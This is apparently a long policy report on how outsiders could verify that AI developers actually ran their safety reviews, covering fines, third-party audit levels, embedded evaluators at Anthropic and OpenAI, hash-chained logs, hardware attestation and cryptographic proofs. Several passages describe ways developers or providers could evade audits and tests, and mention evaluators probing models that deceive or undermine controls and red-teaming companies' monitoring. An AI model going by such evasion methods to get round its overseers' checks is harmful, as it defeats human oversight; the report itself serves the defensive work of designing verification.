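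Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, *p* is probably low. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the act's design, which relies on companies to manage risks but lets government bodies check their claims. They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

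More checking can't make a fine deter if the fine is smaller than the gain, because *p*, the chance of being caught, can't exceed 1. But it could make a large penalty effective. Under the table's assumptions, the EU's fine would not deter a company that saw a 5% chance of being caught, but it would if regular audits raised that chance to 10%.

### What the formula leaves out

The $1 million cap applies to each violation, and one skipped review can involve several. A company might break its framework, publish a misleading summary and then repeat the claim in other statements. If detection were certain, California would need more than 50 violations at the maximum rate to outweigh a $50 million gain. With a 10% chance of detecting the whole scheme, it would need more than 500. A court might reach such numbers if it counted every day or every customer as a violation, but SB 53 contains no instruction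 to count that way. Consumer-protection cases have more potential to produce penalties of this size. At Florida's $10,000 per violation, 5,000 violations would come to $50 million, and a popular chatbot has far more than 5,000 users.

An order to stop selling can cost a company more than a fine, because it takes away the gain from releasing early. The FDA uses this method when it stops reviewing a drugmaker's applications. SB 53 gives California no express power to halt a release over a false statement, but the state might seek an order under its general unfair competition law.

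Customers can also punish a developer. A hospital or bank that bought a model because of a false safety claim may cancel the contract and demand its money back, and the federal government can bar dishonest contractors from new work. A single large contract could be worth more than any fine under SB 53. The threat of losing business is weaker if the customer has built its systems around the model and can't easily replace it, a problem the FDA also found with foreign drug factories.

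Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. Altman's former colleagues questioned his honesty under oath in May 2026, and OpenAI filed for its trillion-dollar offering the next month. The testimony may have lowered what investors would pay, but it didn't stop the company from seeking investment. A proven lie about a dangerous model might do more damage than disputed stories about internal meetings. Even then, some of the damage would fall on honest competitors, because the public would trust their safety claims less.

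The formula also treats the company as one person, although the executive who lies and the shareholders who pay the fine are usually different people. The executive might gain a bonus, a promotion or a win over a rival, and would risk no personal penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Securities and consumer laws can penalize executives personally, and Florida's decision to sue Altman by name shows that states will try to use them. But companies often pay their executives' legal costs and insure them against such claims, at least until a court finds deliberate fraud.

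AI law also has no equivalent of the NRC's bans on individuals, so an executive who lies about a safety review can take a job at another AI developer.

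## Outside auditors of AI developers and who pays them

A developer that lies about a safety review probably runs little risk of being caught as long as detection depends on tips, press reports and subpoenas. Regular outside audits could raise that risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to engage an auditor by 31 December 2026, but the promise does not specify what the auditor may see and publish, or who pays.

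### Checking the review instead of the model

Most outside work on AI models so far has been testing. An evaluator sends the model many prompts, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and checks whether it will help with a cyberattack or deceive its user. The results don't show whether the developer's own review panel met or followed its rules, because a model can pass or fail either way.

To audit the review process, the auditor lists the steps that the developer's written safety framework required for a particular release and looks for evidence that each one happened. This evidence includes the minutes of the meeting where the review panel made its decision, the files the tests produced, and the tickets engineers use to request and track work. The auditor then interviews the people involved, preferably one at a time. Panel members can explain what they saw and approved, and the engineer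 who ran the tests can say which checkpoint she loaded.

Auditors can check these records against one another, much as door data was used to check the operators' logs at Seabrook. Anyone can write minutes afterwards, but inventing tickets, test files and computing records that agree with them is harder, because different people keep these records and each has its own time stamp.

The auditor should pick cases from a list of the models that the company released or used internally. A list of the company's reviews would omit any that were skipped, so an auditor who sampled from it in 2023 could have found every file in order and missed the GPT-4 test in India.

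Even a careful audit can mislead if it covers too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of a model, including research models and variants for particular customers, so an auditor may find the best-known version well controlled and miss a riskier one. The company may also add a tool or relax a filter after the auditor leaves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. It gives the example of whether a company's monitoring covers all its deployments.

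### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor checked and how much was taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues forecast the readiness dates in January 2026, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness |
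|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company states about itself | Use of several model versions, some documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Some model internals, sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
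| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and their weights, and authority to examine any decision, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

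An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks to a few months. It can expose a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents, but it can't show whether the documents match what staff did, so a developer with tidy minutes of a meeting that never took place would pass. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

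At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, gathered by reading release checklists and decision records, asking staff how decisions get made in practice, and repeating a sample of the company's own tests. The auditor also confirms that the model under examination is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding for this level, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to a statement of review status. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which an auditor could be expected to notice a skipped review. An audit at this level would probably have exposed the false count of approved enhancements in 2022, because the panel's papers recorded the real one. It can still miss a well-planned fraud or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

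At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, including exceptions to safety rules. If an executive made up an exemption, an auditor with the authority to question the legal department would be on site at the time.

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception, because at every lower level the company controls some of the evidence that the auditor relies on. It could coach its staff, or train a model on computers that the auditor doesn't know about. AAL-3 makes this much harder, but a company could still tamper with the monitoring equipment to feed the auditors false data. AAL-4 is designed to work even if the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check the same facts without relying on one another, inspectors arrive at short notice, and insiders can earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computing power. Auditors would then quickly detect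 a violation important enough to undermine a key safety claim, though this is not an absolute guarantee.

AAL-4 may be more than most cases need if auditors are only checking review status. This highest level includes hardware checks because a hidden large training run would use thousands of chips. A false report about a meeting can be checked against emails, calendars and the memories of perhaps a dozen people. Auditors with AAL-2 access and the right to follow up anything suspicious would expose most such lies unless everyone involved kept to the same story.

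Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and could gain from demand for audits. The scheme is still more credible than a sales pitch because it lists what each kind of audit would fail to detect. The costs look affordable. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum fine for one violation is also $1 million, so avoiding fines is a poor financial reason to buy an audit.

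### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access achieves little if the auditor would rather not report what it finds. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, one of which kept the normal system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second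 year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

The normal system was largely a sham. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as might be expected if they were inventing passing results.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, made the largest cuts.

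The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment might not get the same result.

### A market with few developers and few auditors

The basic conflict of interest also exists in AI, and a small market makes it worse. Suppose six developers share three auditors, with two clients each. An auditor that offends one client risks half its income, whereas a pollution auditor with 20 client plants would risk 5%.

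Random assignment is much less effective when few auditors are qualified. With three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing the one it would have picked anyway. It will also probably work with all of them within a few years, so auditors would have reason to stay on good terms with every developer. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dropping an auditor straight after a critical report.

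Central payment is easier to apply to AI developers, because it needs only a fund and someone independent to run it. If AAL-2 audits cost $1 million each, auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord once a year would cost about $6 million. The companies could pay in proportion to their revenue, with no say over who received the money.

Repeat checks would need to be adapted for safety reviews, because a past review meeting can't be held again the way a chimney can be measured again. A second team could examine the same minutes and interview the same people without seeing the first team's conclusions. It could also rerun some of the tests on the saved checkpoint. This works only if the developer has kept the checkpoint and the records, which SB 53 does not generally require.

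Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions against a numerical limit and reported to a regulator that could punish the plant. An AI auditor may have to decide whether a company kept a vague promise, and may have no regulator to report to. Checking review status is the part of the job most like measuring pollution, because whether a panel approved a given checkpoint before a given date has a definite answer.

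### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows this material to outsiders, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

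The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes a few kinds of information, including customer data, model design and anything covered by lawyer-client privilege.

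The exclusion for legal advice could matter a lot in an audit of review status. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had said OpenAI's legal department granted an exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. If an executive at Anthropic made a similar claim, the document that would prove or disprove it might be privileged. The METR team could still ask the lawyer, but the lawyer might have to refuse to answer. Anthropic could largely solve this by recording every exemption in an ordinary business document, separate from the legal reasoning behind it.

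Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one. METR may tell readers whether it thought a removal was justified and what access it actually had. The terms that 春夏冬 describes don't give Anthropic a right to delay a report.

These rights soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a short list of categories. Readers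 could see that evidence was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

The same work shows what an outsider can learn by comparing a company's private documents with its public ones. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not false, since it was consistent with the private estimate, but its emphasis was different. The same kind of comparison could reveal a false statement about a safety review.

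METR had published another review on 20 October under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also said that the unpublished material had made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Allowing such an unwelcome finding to be published counts in Anthropic's favour, but a veto can make a reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it.

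### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

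Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

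The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are public in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, and some researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
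| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Its real level of access and its view of the redactions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

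OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that engineers need time to fix. It is much harder to justify if the assessors found that nobody reviewed a model, since customers may be using the model in the meantime.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also had to approve the people taking part. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If Transluce found a problem in one of those models, it could tell the company and its overseers but not the public.

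Under an unusual restriction that Apollo Research describes in an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI signs a statement that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to sign, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

This rule would hamper an audit of review status, because such audits often depend on what people remember. Murati discovered the problem with the GPT-4 Turbo exemption by talking to Jason Kwon. An assessor who had the same conversation under Apollo's terms would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before publishing what Kwon said. One advantage of the rule is that a formal attestation commits the company. If the attestation proved false and concerned catastrophic risk, California could treat it as a false statement by the company, which it couldn't easily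 do with an engineer's informal remark.

OpenAI's directors may gain more from the pilot than the public does. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee otherwise hears about safety evaluations largely from company management.

### Does anyone check whether the reviews took place?

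On paper, embedded evaluators at Anthropic should be able to check whether the company carries out required safety reviews, because those reviews are safety commitments. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, also says evaluators can check that the company keeps its safety commitments and track its decisions about how it builds and deploys models.

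OpenAI's first phase is narrower and covers the alignment of models and the safeguards on them during training and internal use. None of the four assessors' announced tasks includes checking whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a particular model before its release. One of them might still notice a missing review, since Transluce will read safety documents and Apollo will see records of changes to training. But an assessor looking for deceptive models has little reason to compare approval and launch dates.

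Judging by their titles, none of the publications listed in METR's *Updates* is a review of whether a developer followed its safety framework. The list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, tests of models before release, and attempts to defeat companies' monitoring systems. METR has also compared what the frameworks promise, but that comparison can't show whether developers kept their promises.

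Outside reviews of risk reports sometimes come close to checking claims about internal safety reviews. For its updated review of a February 2026 report on automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft is evidence that an internal review was at least under way, but METR used it to judge whether the report's argument was sound, not to check who had approved what and when. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report as METR (2026) described, so outside scrutiny can change what a company tells the public.

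A compliance review would be less ambitious. For each model released in a year, it could list the version reviewed, the dates of the review and the release, any conditions, and whether the auditor had seen the original records. Almost none of that would help a competitor, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report on research speed would seldom apply.

### Independence without fees

Auditors can depend on a client even if they take no money from it. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough for around 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate if it did nothing else. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator can't test a developer's models if it loses access to them, and no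 law obliges the developer to restore that access.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. The case is stronger where it criticises METR's authority, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can end it. The social ties are a real conflict of interest, but METR was blunt about Anthropic's safeguards in its October review, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it.

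Accenture's position is more conventional and in one way worse, because Anthropic pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic says money from a shared pool or from government would be better. Neither source exists yet. Brundage and colleagues would not allow an AAL-3 auditor to take payment from the company it audits, so Accenture could not reach that level while Anthropic pays it, however much access it had.

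Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An assessor that might sell itself to a client has a reason not to embarrass that client. Goodfire's refusal reduces this concern but doesn't rule out a later sale.

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose that AI auditors disclose all financial ties and work under standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for the most lenient terms. People moving between auditors and developers would have to observe a cooling-off period. They also want a nonprofit body with government-approved standards to supervise the auditors and withdraw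 accreditation from bad ones, much as a public board oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

None of these rules alone would make developers buy audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit before buying an advanced model for sensitive work, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

### Secrecy and too few auditors

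Developers have good reasons to keep some information from auditors, especially auditors who also work for their rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. That lets METR compare the companies, but a leak from METR could expose all four. Anthropic has dealt with this partly by separating the six embedded staff from the rest of METR.

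Brundage and colleagues propose further protections that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using its equipment, and a small "clean team" can see the most sensitive material without passing it to colleagues. The public can receive a summary while the directors receive the full report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. This last rule is particularly useful for checking review status. If a developer won't show an auditor the dated approval of a released model, the auditor should not report that it found no problems.

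The shortage of auditors will take longer to fix. METR's six people at Anthropic are few for a company that trains and changes models continually. METR assigned one person for three weeks to test part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and two testers, one of them from another organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses, which suggests that there were more to find. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues also propose letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as security and biology, so that no single organisation needs every skill.

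Checking a claim about a safety review requires fewer rare skills than testing a model for deception. Someone has to understand how the developer names its checkpoints and stores its test results, but most of the work is comparing dates, reading minutes and asking people what they approved. Former Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigators, FDA inspectors and financial auditors have done this kind of work for years. An AI developer could hire a few of them and leave the scarce machine learning experts to examine its models.

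## Proving that the reviewed model is the released model

An auditor who finds a signed, dated approval still has to work out which model it covers, because the company may since have released a newer checkpoint under the same name.

The weights are also only part of what determines a model's behaviour. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before each user's message, and adds filters, tools such as web search, and the software that runs everything. In 2025 the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak they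 affected 16% of requests to one model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Comparing the released weights with the reviewed ones would probably not have revealed any of these problems.

### Linking an approval to a set of files

A developer can link each approval to exact files with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single number among the billions in a model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint.

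The developer first hashes everything that affects the model's behaviour. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for verifying commercial AI services, this includes the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. For a safety review, the developer would also need to hash the filters and the list of tools. Hashing each item separately lets an auditor see later which one changed. Some items vary by design, so the developer hashes a template with a blank for the part that varies, such as today's date in a system prompt.

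The testing software then records the fingerprints, the version of the test, the result and the time, and digitally signs the record. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Panel members sign their decision in the same way, and each needs a personal key for the same reason that the FDA objects to shared logins. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the signature to cover the whole record of a decision, which would stop someone from keeping the signatures on a conditional approval and dropping the conditions.

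The signed records go into an append-only log, where staff can add entries but can't change or delete earlier ones without leaving evidence. The developer regularly sends the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, so trade secrets are no reason to withhold it.

At release, the computer that will run the model hashes the files it has loaded and checks the log for a signed approval of those hashes. If there isn't one, the model doesn't start. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents, in which software can require a signed receipt from one step before permitting the next. Such a check might have stopped the GPT-4 test in India, but only if Microsoft had also installed it on its own servers.

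### How a hash chain exposes a backdated approval

The log's protection comes from a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

*new fingerprint* = *H*(*previous fingerprint*, *new entry*)

Here *H* is the hash function. The example below replaces it with arithmetic that a reader can check by hand. A number stands for each entry's text. Each new fingerprint is 31 times the previous one, plus the entry's number, reduced to its remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint counts as zero.

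| Entry | Number | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: checkpoint A passes its tests | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 5 March: panel approves checkpoint A | 385 | 196 | 196 |
| 9 March: panel approves checkpoint B (forged on 20 March) | 539 | none | 633 |
| 10 March: company releases checkpoint B to testers | 650 | 744 | 333 |
| 12 March: company releases checkpoint B to everyone | 268 | 401 | 621 |

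On 12 March the company sends the fingerprint 401 to a regulator. On 20 March an executive realises that nobody approved checkpoint B and inserts an approval dated 9 March. This changes every later fingerprint, and the last one in the log is now 621. When the regulator asks for the log and recalculates the chain, the result doesn't match the 401 on file. The executive could still add an approval at the end of the log, but it would come after the release.

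With only 997 possible fingerprints, a forger could try different wordings until the log ended in 401 again. A standard modern hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, so the same search would take far too long to be practical.

The protection starts only when a fingerprint leaves the company. If the company deposits one a week, someone can rewrite up to a week of entries without contradicting any deposit. Hourly deposits would narrow that gap with almost no extra effort. A company could also keep two logs and show them to different people, so it should publish the fingerprint or send it to several outsiders who can compare what they received. An independent timestamping service can sign the fingerprint and record the time. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes a check that such a timestamp predates any dispute.

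These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked timestamps to the researchers Haber and Stornetta. It also notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of certificates that identify websites, uses append-only logs across the internet. Such logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. A developer could therefore show an auditor one approval without revealing the rest of the log.

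### Protected hardware

The release check runs on computers that the developer controls, so a dishonest developer could log the approved model and serve a different one. Hardware attestation makes this harder by having a chip sign a statement about the software and files on the machine.

The proof depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. When the environment starts, a secure chip hashes the software in it and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's public key.

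*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such environments to tie a test result to a model. The developer and the auditor each confirm that the environment is genuine. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights and the auditor sends it the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's files. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the result and the hashes of the weights, the test code and the test questions. When a customer later queries the model, another environment hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the published statement. The model's answer arrives with a signed link to the test result.

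The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, or standard tests, through a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on ordinary processors, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI. For 100,000 tokens, the cost was $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on a similar computer without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. On these figures, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected computer.

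Nvidia's recent GPUs have a protected mode that slows them far less. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured a 3% loss of output on an H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, although the first token took 16% longer. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8% on the same chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported delays of roughly 21 to 30%. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced the loss to 1 to 3%, but standard software lost 30 to 40% until they reconfigured it. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, so their low figure is best read as what a skilled operator can achieve. Even so, the slowdown is no longer a strong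 argument against attestation.

A better objection concerns trust. Song argues that attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers have also found ways to attack protected environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that a customer can choose which maker to trust, but then a single broken environment could leak the weights.

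Their protocol also lets a developer test a compressed copy of a model and serve the full one, as long as the environment itself made the copy and certified where it came from. The reviewed model can therefore still differ from the released one. The compressed model answered 51% of the general knowledge questions correctly and the full model 59%, and compression caused part of that difference. A safety result for one version is weak evidence about the other, so a reviewer should test the version that customers will get.

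### Mathematical proofs of a test result

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and runs the test. It then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the test answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed that such proofs can establish that a model with secret weights reached a stated score.

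Until recently, this took too much computing time to be feasible for large models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) quoted an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM, an earlier system, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving 4,096 tokens from a larger model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents.

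The improvement is smaller than it appears from those figures. The 18-day estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, but a single pass can cover all the tokens of a finished text. Solberg compares the systems per parameter and per token and finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

At Sable's prices, proving a safety test of 500 prompts at 4,096 tokens each on a 32-billion-parameter model would cost $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours. That is affordable for a review that happens once per version, at least for a model of this size. Proving every answer given to customers would be too expensive, because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer.

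Sable has two limits that matter for safety reviews. First, its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Second, its proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic varies from run to run. That version's preferred next token matched the original's in 86.3% of cases. The proofs therefore cover the released model only if the developer releases the whole-number version.

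Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that proves a model's output while keeping its weights hidden. According to Solberg, it handles a Llama model with about 400 billion parameters and proves roughly 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each proof checks only one token of the output. FlashProve uses a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, and this version's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

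Song's design keeps the developer's normal arithmetic and checks random samples of the work. Suppose a provider cheats on half of the computation. One random sample misses the cheating with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that could make 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability of at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in two trillion. Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in all. The design gives no guarantee against a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. A swapped system prompt doesn't benefit from this tolerance, because each proof checks the hidden prompts directly.

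The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof at a lighter setting for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses a faster method in place of full proofs. The method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation and 12 milliseconds to check a sample of it, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a comparable calculation in full.

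### Testing the public interface

Customers usually see only a model's answers, but they can test whether two services run the same model by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing the answers.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared commercial services with the Llama weights that Meta had published. They used 20 to 25 prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and measured how much a service's answers differed from those of the published weights. They then calculated how often chance would produce a difference that large if the models were identical. In simulations with a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 services at less than $1 each. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the test flagged 11 services, and chance would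 explain fewer than one of those.

Cai and colleagues found that a provider can easily defeat this test by using a compressed model for only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers of GPT models, warns that passing it does not guarantee that a service is honest.

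A newer test relies on models giving some answers more often than others when asked to pick a number or a colour. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a service five such questions, 50 times each. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

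The test also reacts to changes that don't alter the model. Even minor changes to the system prompt or settings often trigger it for some models, and larger changes trigger it every time for GPT-6 Sol. This is partly useful in a safety review, since the panel may not have considered the new prompt. But the test can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model.

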